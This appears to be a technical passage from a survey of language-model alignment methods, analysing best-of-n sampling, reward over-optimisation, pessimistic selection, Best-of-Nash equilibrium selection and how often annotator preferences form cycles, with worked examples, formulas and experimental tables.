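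In the twenty-annotator example, the fitted rewards for A, B and C are 0, 0 and 0.20. Best-of-n sampling returns C if at least one of the n draws is C, which has probability 1 − (2/3)^n. A and B share the remaining probability if ties are broken at random.

| n | Probability of C | Annotators prefer it to the reference policy | Strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 50.0% | Always C, 53.3% |
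| 2 | 0.56 | 51.1% | Always C, 52.2% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 52.3% | Always B, 53.0% |
| 16 | 0.998 | 53.3% | Always B, 55.0% |

At n = 4, the probability of C is 65/81. As n grows, the policy approaches always giving C, the response with the highest reward, whereas the Nash policy gives C only a third of the time. The first few samples bring the policy slightly closer to equilibrium, because C is the strongest opponent of the reference policy and giving C more often reduces C's advantage. With more samples, B becomes the strongest opponent, and its advantage grows with n.

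Raising n therefore has much the same effect as lowering τ. In this example, best-of-4 is exactly the RLHF policy at τ = 0.096 and best-of-16 is exactly the RLHF policy at τ = 0.028, but only because the rewards take just two values. For the general case, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives an approximation under strong assumptions, in which the equivalent τ is roughly the standard deviation of the rewards divided by √(2 log n). With the paper's correction for moderate n, the equivalent τ is about 0.62 standard deviations at 16 samples and about 0.32 at 1,000, so halving it takes about sixty times as many samples.

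### Win rate and distance from the reference policy

If no scores tie, best-of-n sampling beats a single response from the reference policy with probability n/(n + 1), which is 80% for n = 4 and 99% for n = 99. Suppose n + 1 responses are drawn from the reference policy, with n going to best-of-n sampling and the last to the opponent. Each response is equally likely to have the highest score, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n + 1). Beirami and colleagues prove that ties can only lower the win rate of best-of-n sampling.

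These win rates are based on reward model scores, with any higher score counted as a certain win. Annotators may see much less difference. In the example, best-of-4 has a 73% win rate over the reference policy by reward score (it would be 80% without ties), but annotators prefer it only 52.3% of the time.

The KL divergence takes one more step. Without ties, the log-ratio log(π_n(y) / π_ref(y)) is log n + (n − 1) log F(y). For a response from the reference policy, F(y) is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one. For the best of n it is the largest of n such numbers, and the average of its logarithm is −1/n. The divergence is therefore

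KL(π_n ‖ π_ref) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues show that this formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound when individual responses have non-negligible probability. At n = 4 in the example, the formula gives 0.64, but the true divergence is 0.46. As n grows, the formula grows without limit, while the true divergence can't exceed log 3, about 1.10. The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, and it overstates the divergence for prompts with one obvious answer, such as a question about the capital of France. Published comparisons that relied on it have therefore made best-of-n sampling look slightly worse than it is.

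### Why the trade is nearly the best available

Developers want a high win rate without moving far from the reference policy. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, work out which policy has the highest win rate at each KL divergence. With no ties, it is

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(c F(y)) / N,

where c sets the distance from the reference policy. This is IPO's solution with the reference policy as the fixed opponent and c = 1/τ, if everyone prefers the response with the higher score.

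Best-of-n sampling instead multiplies the reference probability by F(y)^(n−1), which equals exp((n − 1) log F(y)). It is therefore the RLHF policy for a reward of log F(y) and a KL strength of 1/(n − 1). For responses near the top of the ranking, log F(y) is close to F(y) − 1, so the two policies weight them in nearly the same way. The gap in win rate is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n sampling wins 66.7% of comparisons and the best policy at the same divergence wins 67.6%.

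A method can achieve a high win rate for its divergence and still need many samples. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n sampling with "rewind-and-repeat", which draws responses until one passes a score threshold. If a tenth of responses pass, rewind-and-repeat takes ten draws on average and wins 95% of comparisons at a divergence of 2.30. Best-of-26 wins 96.3% at the same divergence but needs 26 draws, while best-of-10 wins 90.9%.

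The optimality result also takes the reward model's ranking as correct and the reference policy as the only opponent.

### When more samples make answers worse

Reward models make mistakes, and choosing the response with the highest score favours responses that the model overrates. Suppose one response in a thousand is bad but gets the top score because of a flaw in the reward model. Best-of-10 returns such a response about 1% of the time, best-of-100 about 10% and best-of-1,000 about 63%. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

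Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without paying for human labels at every step. A reward model with six billion parameters played the role of the human population. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then selected responses with the proxies. The proxy's score kept rising with n, while the large model's "gold" score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

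R(d) = d (α − β d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level when d is twice that. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

PPO also over-optimised, but its gold score followed a different curve, and it used far more KL divergence for the same gain. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Methods without a separate reward model can also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for PPO's gold score also fits the win rates of DPO and similar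 methods, as judged by GPT-4.

For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must be worst among the responses that it scores highest. If the proxy score were just the gold score plus independent noise without extreme values, the gold score would still rise with the proxy score on average, though by less than the proxy score does.

More preference data delays the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and n up to 8,192. They varied the number of comparisons m from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached. The peak gain was linear in √log m, with an R² of 0.99 for the smallest proxy. A line in log m fitted that proxy's results almost as well, but tests on the two larger proxies favoured √log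 m. Raising m from 3,000 to 300,000 increases √log m by only a quarter.

Their theory assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed. The largest possible gain is then proportional to the square root of the KL divergence or of roughly log m, whichever is smaller, where m is the number of comparisons. Once the divergence exceeds about log m, the data can't support any further gain. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of about log n − 1, so the useful number of samples grows as a power of m.

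Both experiments used comparisons from a single gold model, so they don't test what happens when annotators disagree. In the three-response example, a large n moves the policy away from equilibrium even though the reward model has unlimited data.

### Coverage and pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how close any method can get to a good policy π* when it can only draw responses from the reference policy and score them with an imperfect reward model. The answer depends on the reward model's error ε, defined as the root-mean-square difference from the true reward on the reference policy's responses, and on coverage:

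C(π*) = average over y drawn from π* of π*(y) / π_ref(y).

Coverage measures how rare π*'s responses are under the reference policy, so lower is better. A policy that always gives C in the example has a coverage of 3, while one that always gives a response the reference policy produces once in a thousand draws has a coverage of 1,000. Huang and colleagues prove that every method has a worst case in which its expected reward falls short of π*'s by at least a quarter of √C(π*) × ε.

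For best-of-n sampling, leaving out constants and logarithms, they bound the shortfall by

C(π*) / n + ε √n.

As n grows, the first term falls because the sample is more likely to contain a response as good as π*'s, but the second rises because the sample is also more likely to contain a response that the reward model badly overrates. At the best n, the bound on the shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3), and there are cases where the shortfall is no smaller than this. Reducing the reward model's error by a factor of 1,000 would therefore reduce the bound by a factor of only 100, while an ideal method's bound would fall by a factor of 1,000.

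Best-of-n sampling matches the ideal rate if the ratio π*(y) / π_ref(y) is not large for any response. This condition is natural when answers are simply right or wrong, because the obvious choice of π* is the reference policy restricted to correct answers, which makes the ratio the same for every correct answer.

For other cases, Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which averages the squared difference between π(y) / π_ref(y) and one. With κ as the strength of this penalty, the best policy is

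π(y) = π_ref(y) max(0, (r(y) − λ) / κ),

where the threshold λ makes the probabilities add up to one. A response's weight grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds λ, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially, so one overrated response has less influence. The program draws n responses to estimate λ, then accepts each response with a probability proportional to its weight and returns the first that it accepts.

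Linear weights also reduce the number of draws needed for sampling. If rewards lie between zero and one and κ is 0.1, no response's probability can rise by more than a factor of 11. Under a KL penalty with τ = 0.1, the factor can approach e^10, or about 22,000, and rejection sampling needs on the order of that many draws. The correct acceptance rule in Nash-RS needs many draws for the same reason.

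Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, using Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini as the reference policy and a budget of 8,192 samples. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single response.

| Reward model | Best-of-n sampling | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
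| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Pessimism helped most with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n sampling did worse than no selection. With the two strongest, it made no clear difference. The setup also favoured pessimism, since the researchers chose the best κ for each row but didn't look for the best n. They attribute many of the small differences to the right-or-wrong scoring, the case where their theory predicts that best-of-n sampling will do well.

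The case against best-of-n sampling also depends on measuring success by average reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that average reward means little when people only compare responses, so they measure win rate instead. They show that, by this measure, best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the χ² method can do much worse. The earlier worst cases relied on rare responses with very high rewards, which greatly affect the average reward but barely change the win rate. Which measure is better depends on whether strength of preference should count, so a developer who thinks some rare answers are far more valuable than others still has reason to prefer the analysis by Huang and colleagues.

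Too large an n leads to over-optimisation even when responses are scored by win rate. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block rank the n responses and return one at random from the top fraction, such as the top tenth. As n grows, this approaches the reference policy restricted to its highest-scoring tenth, the same policy that rewind-and-repeat produces. With the top tenth, no response can become more than ten times as likely as under the reference policy. In the earlier example, where one response in a thousand exploits a flaw, picking from the top tenth of 1,000 samples returns a bad response 1% of the time instead of 63%. Someone still has to choose the fraction, but drawing more samples is no longer dangerous.

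Other work tries to identify which high scores may be unreliable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reverses a reinforcement learning technique that rewards exploration. When a trained predictor makes a large error on a response, the method treats the error as a sign that the response is unfamiliar and lowers its score. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several reward models, adjusts their weights and changes how varied the reference model's responses are. It reports tests on mathematics and questions about images.

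*Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that the useful amount of pessimism depends on how the scores are distributed. When most candidates have similar scores, a cautious rule wastes samples because it seldom picks the better ones. When a few scores are far above the rest, those scores are more likely to be errors, so caution is more useful.

Pessimism protects against errors in the reward model, but it doesn't resolve disagreement among annotators. In the example, the χ² policy at κ = 0.1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.11, 0.11 and 0.78, almost the same as RLHF at τ = 0.1. Below κ = 0.067 it always chooses C. Changing the target requires a different selection rule, such as Hosseini and colleagues' Best-of-Nash, which chooses among the samples by computing an equilibrium.

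### Training a model to imitate the best sample

A developer can avoid generating n responses per answer at inference time by training the model on the selected responses. The model generates several responses to each training prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring ones with the ordinary next-token loss. Lambert describes this as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field, with no standard implementation. WebGPT, Anthropic's early helpful and harmless assistant and Llama 2 Chat all used it. Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) is a formal version of the method.

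With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, fine-tuning on the best of n responses reproduces the best-of-n policy, because the next-token loss is lowest when the model matches the distribution of its training data. Fine-tuning on the top few responses to each prompt instead approximates the top-fraction policy of Sriraman and Block.

Repeated training on the best samples compounds the selection. If a model imitates best-of-4 perfectly and is then trained for a second round with the same reward model, the result is best-of-16, because the probability that a response scores no higher than y goes from F(y) to F(y)^4 and then to F(y)^16. Five such rounds amount to best-of-1,024. A series of mild rounds can therefore push the model well past the point where the gold score peaks, although imperfect imitation slows this down.

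In practice imitation can be very imperfect. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, on the best of eight responses and saw only a marginal improvement. Part of the trouble is that the recipe throws away seven responses out of eight. Their alternative, BoNBoN, adds an IPO loss on the best and worst response to each prompt. The loss pushes the log-ratio of the best response above that of the worst by

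(n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

which is the average gap under the best-of-n policy. For n = 8 the target is 18.2, equivalent to running IPO with τ = 0.028, so there is no KL strength to tune.

Gui and colleagues write that the best-of-n policy minimises both the next-token loss and the IPO loss, but a calculation for n = 2 shows that this isn't quite right for the IPO loss. The best-of-2 policy has the correct average gap of 1, but the gap varies so much between pairs that the expected loss is also 1, the same as for the untrained reference policy. The loss is lowest, at 1/3, for the policy proportional to π_ref(y) exp(2F(y)). That policy is in the family with the best trade-off between win rate and divergence, and its win rate of 65.7% is close to best-of-2's 66.7%. The mistake therefore makes little difference at n = 2, but it means that different policies minimise the two losses that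 BoNBoN combines.

The BoNBoN experiments used Anthropic's dialogue data and a summarisation dataset, with n = 8. BoNBoN reached high win rates with little change in response length, whereas DPO and IPO settings with comparable win rates nearly doubled the average length. The next-token loss helps limit length by keeping the best response likely. With the IPO loss alone, probability tended to move to very long responses. The same off-the-shelf reward model ranked the training responses and judged the results, so the experiments measure how well BoNBoN imitates selection by that model, not whether people prefer its answers.

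*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) also trains a model to match the best-of-n policy, but it minimises a weighted sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The divergence from the best-of-n policy to the model is large when the model misses responses that selection would return. The divergence in the other direction is large when the model produces responses that selection would rarely return. Each training step imitates selection from a moving anchor, a recent version of the model instead of the original, so the selection compounds as in repeated fine-tuning. The Google DeepMind researchers report that BOND improved Gemma models on several benchmarks compared with other RLHF algorithms.

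### What "rejection sampling" means

Gao and colleagues use "rejection sampling" as another name for best-of-n sampling. In the work on Llama 2 and Anthropic's assistant, the term means keeping the top-scoring responses for training. Both uses refer to filtering by reward, whereas Nash-RS is named after the statistical technique called rejection sampling.

Statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO), from *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023), does use the statistical technique. Its target is the RLHF policy π_r. The program draws a response from the reference policy and accepts it with probability

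exp((r(y) − r_max) / τ),

where r_max is the highest reward among the responses not yet accepted. The accepted responses then supply pairs for preference optimisation. This addresses a weakness of offline DPO, whose training pairs may look nothing like the responses of the policy it is trying to reach.

Nash-RS instead targets the worst-case opponent. The table compares the three in the twenty-annotator example. The RSO row describes the first response the program accepts, and the Nash-RS row uses the correct acceptance rule at the end of training.

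| Method | Which candidates it keeps | Share kept | Kept candidates (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | The highest reward of four | 25% | (0.10, 0.10, 0.80) |
| RSO, τ = 0.1 | Each with probability exp((r(y) − r_max) / τ) | 42% | (0.11, 0.11, 0.79) |
| Nash-RS, τ = 0.1 | Each with probability exp(−P(π ≻ y) / τ) | 0.7% | (0.25, 0.33, 0.42) |

The methods also use the kept responses differently. Best-of-n sampling returns them to the user or trains the model to imitate them, and RSO turns them into training pairs. Nash-RS uses them only as opponents for the current policy's responses. RSO can draw all its samples before training because the rewards stay fixed, whereas Nash-RS needs new samples throughout training.

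## Best-of-Nash: choosing among samples by equilibrium

Best-of-n sampling uses a score to pick the best response in a sample, but there may be no best response when preferences form a cycle. In September 2026, Hosseini and colleagues proposed Best-of-Nash, which also draws N responses but chooses among them by solving the preference game. (They abbreviate it to BoN, which usually means best-of-n sampling.) Like best-of-n sampling, Best-of-Nash works with models that developers can only query over the internet.

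### A game among the samples

For each prompt, the program draws responses y₁, …, y_N from the reference policy, and a preference model estimates P(y_i ≻ y_j) for every pair. The program then solves a linear program over policies π that use only the sampled responses:

maximise v, subject to Σ_j π(y_j) P(y_j ≻ y_i) ≥ v for every i.

The sum is π's win rate against y_i, so v is the lowest win rate against any sampled response. The solution is the Nash policy of a smaller game in which both players must choose from the sample. To answer the user, the program draws one response from this policy.

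The method has no KL penalty, but the sample size N limits how far the output can move from the reference policy. The method can only return a response it has drawn, so no response can become more than N times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

In the twenty-annotator example, four draws from the reference policy can come out in 3⁴ = 81 equally likely ways.

| Distinct responses in the sample | Number of draws | What Best-of-Nash returns |
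|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | That response |
| Two | 42 (14 for each pair) | The one that a majority prefers |
| Three | 36 | A, B or C with probability 1/6, 1/2 or 1/3 |

Of the 81 draws, A is the only response in one, beats B in 14 and gets a sixth of the last 36, for a total of 21. The same count gives B 1 + 14 + 18 = 33 and C 1 + 14 + 12 = 27. Averaged over all draws, the output probabilities of A, B and C are (0.26, 0.41, 0.33).

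Larger samples are more likely to contain all three responses, which brings the output closer to the Nash policy, whereas with best-of-n sampling they move the output further from it.

| N | Samples with all three responses | Best-of-Nash output (A, B, C) | Duality gap, Best-of-Nash | Duality gap, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.067 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 44% | (0.26, 0.41, 0.33) | 0.037 | 0.060 |
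| 8 | 88% | (0.19, 0.48, 0.33) | 0.008 | 0.092 |
| 16 | 99.5% | (0.17, 0.50, 0.33) | 0.0003 | 0.100 |

With two samples, Best-of-Nash has no effect here, because each response beats one of the others and loses to the other. Once a response is in the sample, extra copies of it don't change its total probability. If the model worded B in three ways, Best-of-Nash would divide B's half of the probability among the three versions.

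### Solving the game without a linear program

The time to solve the linear program grows roughly as N^3.5, so Hosseini and colleagues offer a faster method, Nash Mirror Descent (NMD). NMD adjusts probabilities over the N samples for one prompt, unlike Nash-MD, which trains a language model's weights.

NMD keeps two policies, π and π', which both start by giving every sample the same probability. In each round it computes every response's win rate against π_t and makes two updates with step size η:

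π'_{t+1}(y) ∝ π'_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t))

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π'_{t+1}(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)).

The symbol ∝ means the program rescales the results to add up to one. The first update keeps a running record of past win rates. The second counts the latest win rates again, as a guess at the next round's win rates. After T rounds, NMD returns the average of π₁ to π_T.

Suppose the sample contains A, B and C once each and η = 1. C does best against the uniform policy, so the first round moves π to (0.32, 0.32, 0.36). B beats C, so B now does better than A, and the next round raises B's probability relative to A's.

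This is an optimistic method of the kind that *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2013) applied to two-player games. In a game with K choices, the guess reduces the number of rounds needed for an error of ε from about log K / ε² to about log K / ε, according to *Towards Characterizing the First-order Query Complexity of Learning (Approximate) Nash Equilibria* (Hadiji et al., 2023). For NMD with 64 samples, 882 rounds are enough to ensure that no sampled response beats the average policy more than 51% of the time, as judged by the preference model.

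Hosseini and colleagues report that NMD's win rate barely changes with its regularisation parameter, 1/η. This is not very surprising, because the parameter penalises distance from the previous round's policy, not from the reference policy. It therefore affects how quickly NMD approaches the equilibrium, but not which equilibrium it approaches. Their proof uses η = ½, while their main experiments used η = 1.

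### What the guarantee requires

The sample's equilibrium can differ from the true Nash policy because the preference model is wrong or the sample lacks an important response. Let ε be the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs drawn from the reference policy. Hosseini and colleagues use universal coverage, C_uni, to measure how well the reference policy covers the possible responses. C_uni is the largest coverage C(π) of any policy π.

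The duality gap of Best-of-Nash is provably at most 3 ε C_uni if N is at least 4 C_uni log(2/ε). For NMD, the bound is 5 ε C_uni.

They also prove that no method can do better than ε C_uni / (2√2) in the worst case. Suppose there are K equally likely responses, and the preference model gives y₁ a small margin δ over each of the others, which all tie with one another. The true preference could be for y₁ over y₂ by 3δ, or for y₂ over y₁ by δ. The algorithm receives the same numbers either way, so the safest choice is to give y₁ half of the probability, which still leaves a gap of at least δ.

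The preference model is wrong by 2δ on only one pair, which makes up 2 of the K² possible draws. Its average error is ε = 2√2 δ / K, so δ = εK / (2√2), where K is the universal coverage in this case. Because the construction requires equally likely responses, it shows that the bound has the right form for a uniform reference policy, but doesn't show this for every reference policy.

Hosseini and colleagues contrast this with selection by reward, where Huang and colleagues found that the best achievable error grows as √C(π*) times the reward model's error. If there are 100 equally likely responses and π* always gives the same one, √C(π*) is 10 and C_uni is 100. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that poor coverage does more harm when preferences are general.

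That contrast arises partly because the two analyses measure success differently. The square root applies to average reward, whereas Sriraman and Block measure win rate. Their bound for best-of-n sampling grows in proportion to the largest value of π*(y) / π_ref(y), up to logarithmic factors, even though they assume a true reward. They also define the reward model's error differently, as the share of pairs it ranks wrongly, so the formulas are not directly comparable.

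The other, more fundamental difference is that selection by reward only has to find a response as good as those of π*, whereas a Nash method must also identify which responses could beat its answer. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) describes coverage of high-quality responses as necessary and sufficient for best-of-n sampling to succeed.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves that this matters when learning from a stored dataset. It constructs two games in which the reference policy gives every response at least half as often as a Nash policy does, yet any algorithm has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 in one of the games, however many comparisons it receives. The paper also shows that the reference policy need only cover a nearly optimal reply to each policy, rather than every policy itself.

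### The rarest response

Universal coverage has a simple form. Coverage is an average of the ratio π(y) / π_ref(y). Since π(y) is at most one, this ratio is at most 1 / π_ref(y), which is largest for the response that the reference policy is least likely to give. A policy that always gives that response reaches this maximum. Therefore

C_uni = 1 / (probability of the reference policy's least likely response).

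In the example, C_uni is 3. If the preference model's error is 0.01, the theorem requires 64 samples and guarantees a gap of at most 0.09. That bound is barely better than the gap of 0.10 from always giving C. With accurate preferences, 16 samples reduce the gap to 0.0003, so the bound can be very loose.

The bound is of no practical use for long texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. The least likely has a probability of at most 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, so C_uni is at least 10⁵⁰⁰. Even to guarantee a gap smaller than one, which every policy has anyway, the theorem would require more than 10⁵⁰⁰ samples and a preference model with an error below about 10⁻⁵⁰⁰.

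The theorem is more useful when there are few possible answers, or when the preference model treats all wordings of an answer alike, so that each answer counts as one response. For ordinary text, a weaker guarantee still holds. According to the preference model, none of the N sampled responses beats the Best-of-Nash policy more than half the time.

### Experiments

Hosseini and colleagues tested both methods on 100 prompts from each of three datasets: TLDR (summarisation), HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) and UltraFeedback (following instructions). An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model generated 64 responses per prompt, and a preference model of the same size compared them. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then judged each chosen response against a reference answer from the dataset. It judged every pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a draw.

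The table gives expected win rates, which count a draw as half a win. The last column comes from the paper's appendix, where a baseline called Borda Best-of-N used the same preference estimates to choose the response with the highest average win rate against the rest of the sample.

| Dataset | Single response | Best-of-Nash | NMD | Borda Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 72.5% |
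| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% | 45.7% |

With 100 prompts, the standard error of each figure is at most five percentage points. The gains on HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback are far too large to be noise, and the gain on TLDR is less certain. The differences between the three selection methods are too small to rank them.

The selection methods score similarly partly because they often choose the same response. In 73.8% of the 64-response samples that Hosseini and colleagues checked, the Borda winner was also the Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium was to choose that response every time. If Best-of-Nash won ten percentage points more often than Borda Best-of-N on the other samples, its overall win rate would be only 2.6 points higher.

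The evaluation also doesn't test whether the policy protects against the strongest opponent, as a Nash policy should. The judge compared every response with one fixed answer, and Hosseini and colleagues do not report duality gaps. The experiments therefore show that a preference model can select better responses, but not that choosing them by equilibrium helps.

On TLDR, Best-of-Nash performed almost as well as a version of the same Llama model trained with DPO. The DPO model's training data came from HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, so the comparison left out those two datasets. As a result, it was evaluated on a task outside its training data.

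Ordinary best-of-n sampling is one of the appendix's three baselines, but it is tested only on HelpSteer2. Hosseini and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a preference model from the same four-billion-parameter model on the same comparisons, which makes this the fairest test of whether pairwise preferences improve on a reward. With 128 samples per prompt, the win rate was 64.0% for best-of-n sampling and 68.0% for Best-of-Nash, compared with 47.0% for a single response. If this test also used 100 prompts, however, the four-point difference is smaller than the standard error of either figure.

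The remaining baseline is a 0.6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with Nash-MD on HelpSteer2. Fine-tuning raised its expected win rate from 34.2% to 41.5%. Without fine-tuning, the same model reached 50.5% with Best-of-Nash and 52.0% with NMD. (The paper's text gives 40.5% for Nash-MD, but the wins and draws in its table add up to 41.5%.) However, the fine-tuned model generates one response per answer instead of 64. It was also trained for only one pass over the data, and its mixture setting of 0.5 was outside the range that worked best for Munos and colleagues. The result is therefore weak evidence for preferring selection to training in general.

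### The cost of comparing every pair

Best-of-n sampling with 64 responses makes 64 calls to a reward model. Best-of-Nash compares 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs, and with 128 responses it compares 8,128. If the preference model's output depends on which response comes first, judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. NMD doesn't reduce the number of calls, because its first round already needs every response's win rate against all the others. It speeds up solving the game, but a game with 64 choices takes little computation to solve, so the comparisons are likely to take much longer.

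Hosseini and colleagues suggest future work on choosing which pairs to compare. Existing theory helps only with very large samples. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/2-Well-Supported Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2022) cites a method that finds an approximate equilibrium with about N log N / ε⁴ comparisons, where ε is now the allowed error in the equilibrium. For 64 responses and an error of 0.1, that is about 2.7 million comparisons, far more than the 2,016 possible pairs.

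A knockout tournament needs far fewer comparisons than judging every pair. Responses are compared in pairs, the winners advance, and one response remains after N − 1 comparisons. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses this format as an alternative to comparing every pair. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, decide each match by a vote among language models that each judge one aspect, such as logical soundness. With eight candidates per problem, their method scored highest in 14 of 15 combinations of task and generating model, ahead of selection by a reward model.

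A knockout tournament does not compute an equilibrium, and when preferences form a cycle, the winner depends on the bracket. In the example, whichever response sits out the first match wins. If A and B meet first, A wins and then loses to C. With a random bracket, each response therefore wins a third of the time, the same rate at which the reference policy produces it.

A Condorcet winner wins any knockout tournament, so a developer could reduce the number of comparisons in Best-of-Nash without changing its output. With 64 responses, a knockout takes 63 comparisons, and its winner meets six opponents. Comparing it with the other 57 shows whether it is the Condorcet winner, for a total of 120 comparisons. If it is, the program returns it. Otherwise the program compares the remaining pairs and solves the game as usual. If 73.8% of samples have a Condorcet winner, the average falls from 2,016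 comparisons to about 620.

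## How often preferences contain cycles

When a sample contains a Condorcet winner, a developer can find it with a simple tournament and doesn't need to compute an equilibrium. A Nash target differs most from a reward target when preferences form a cycle, so its usefulness depends on how common cycles are. Theory seems to imply that cycles are nearly certain. Measurements are harder to interpret, and most cover the preferences of language models acting as judges rather than those of people.

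### When scores can match every majority

Liu and colleagues ask when it is possible to score responses so that y scores higher than y' whenever more than half of annotators prefer y. This requires less than the Bradley–Terry model does, because only the order of the scores matters. They prove that such scores exist if and only if the preferences contain no cycle.

The twenty-annotator example showed why no scores can match a cycle. The other half of the proof is that scores can match the majority preferences if there is no cycle. In that case, a walk that starts at any response and keeps moving to one that a majority prefers never returns to an earlier response, so it must end at one that nothing beats. We give that response the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

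If there are no ties, checking groups of three is enough to tell whether a cycle exists. Suppose y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and so on until the last response beats y₁. If y₃ beats y₁, the first three responses form a cycle. If y₁ beats y₃, leaving out y₂ gives a shorter cycle, and repeating this step eventually gives a cycle of three.

### Cycles in random rankings

To estimate how often cycles occur, Liu and colleagues begin with a classical assumption called impartial culture. Each annotator independently picks a ranking of the responses, and all rankings are equally likely. With three annotators and three responses, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or 5.6%.

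The chance of a cycle grows quickly with the number of responses, n. For three or more annotators, Liu and colleagues prove that it is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. When the number of annotators is odd, the exponential rate follows from splitting the responses into n/3 separate groups of three. An annotator's order within one group is independent of their order within the others, so each group independently has at least a 5.6% chance of forming a cycle. With 300 responses, the chance that none of the 100 groups forms a cycle is at most about 0.3%.

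The first version of their paper also quotes a 1973 formula for very large panels, which puts the chance of a cycle at 1 − n!/2^(n(n−1)/2). For three responses this gives 25%, but the correct figure under impartial culture is 8.8%. The formula assumes the majorities on different pairs are independent, but they are correlated because an annotator who ranks y₁ first prefers it to both y₂ and y₃. The formula would be right if a separate group of annotators judged each pair.

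A cycle among mediocre responses doesn't matter if another response beats them all, so the chance of a Condorcet winner is more relevant. Liu and colleagues show that, for a fixed m, it falls as

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

up to logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. The rate is n^(−1/2) for three annotators and n^(−2/3) for five, and it approaches 1/n for large odd panels. Without a Condorcet winner, the Nash policy has to be mixed.

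The exponent comes from how highly all three annotators must rank a winner. Suppose each of them ranks a certain response within the top fraction u of the list. Another response beats it if at least two annotators prefer the other one, which happens with probability roughly u². For the response to remain unbeaten after about n such comparisons, u must be no larger than about n^(−1/2). All three annotators rank it that highly with probability about n^(−3/2), and any of the n responses could be the winner, so the probability that a winner exists is about n^(−1/2).

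### What happens with a larger panel

The published version of the paper extends these results to the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each response i has a weight λᵢ. An annotator ranks the responses from best to worst, choosing each one from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights all lie between two fixed positive bounds, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls at the same rate as before. Liu and colleagues also allow a minority of the annotators to have arbitrary rankings.

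A simple check changes what these theorems mean for language models. Under the Luce model, an annotator ranks i above j with probability

λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λᵢ as the score of response i. So when the weights differ, the whole population's preferences contain no cycle, and the response with the largest weight is the Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues prove this for Bradley–Terry preferences elsewhere in the paper. The cycles in their probability theorems must therefore come from the panel having few annotators.

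The table shows the chance of a cycle among three responses.

| Weights | Three annotators | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 4 : 2 : 1 | 2.5% | 0% |

With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the probability of a cycle is already below 0.1% for 101 annotators. With equal weights, cycles persist in large panels, but only because the population is evenly split on every pair, so chance decides each majority. Giving every response the same score would represent this even split perfectly. In a panel of 10,000, a typical majority would be about 50.4%.

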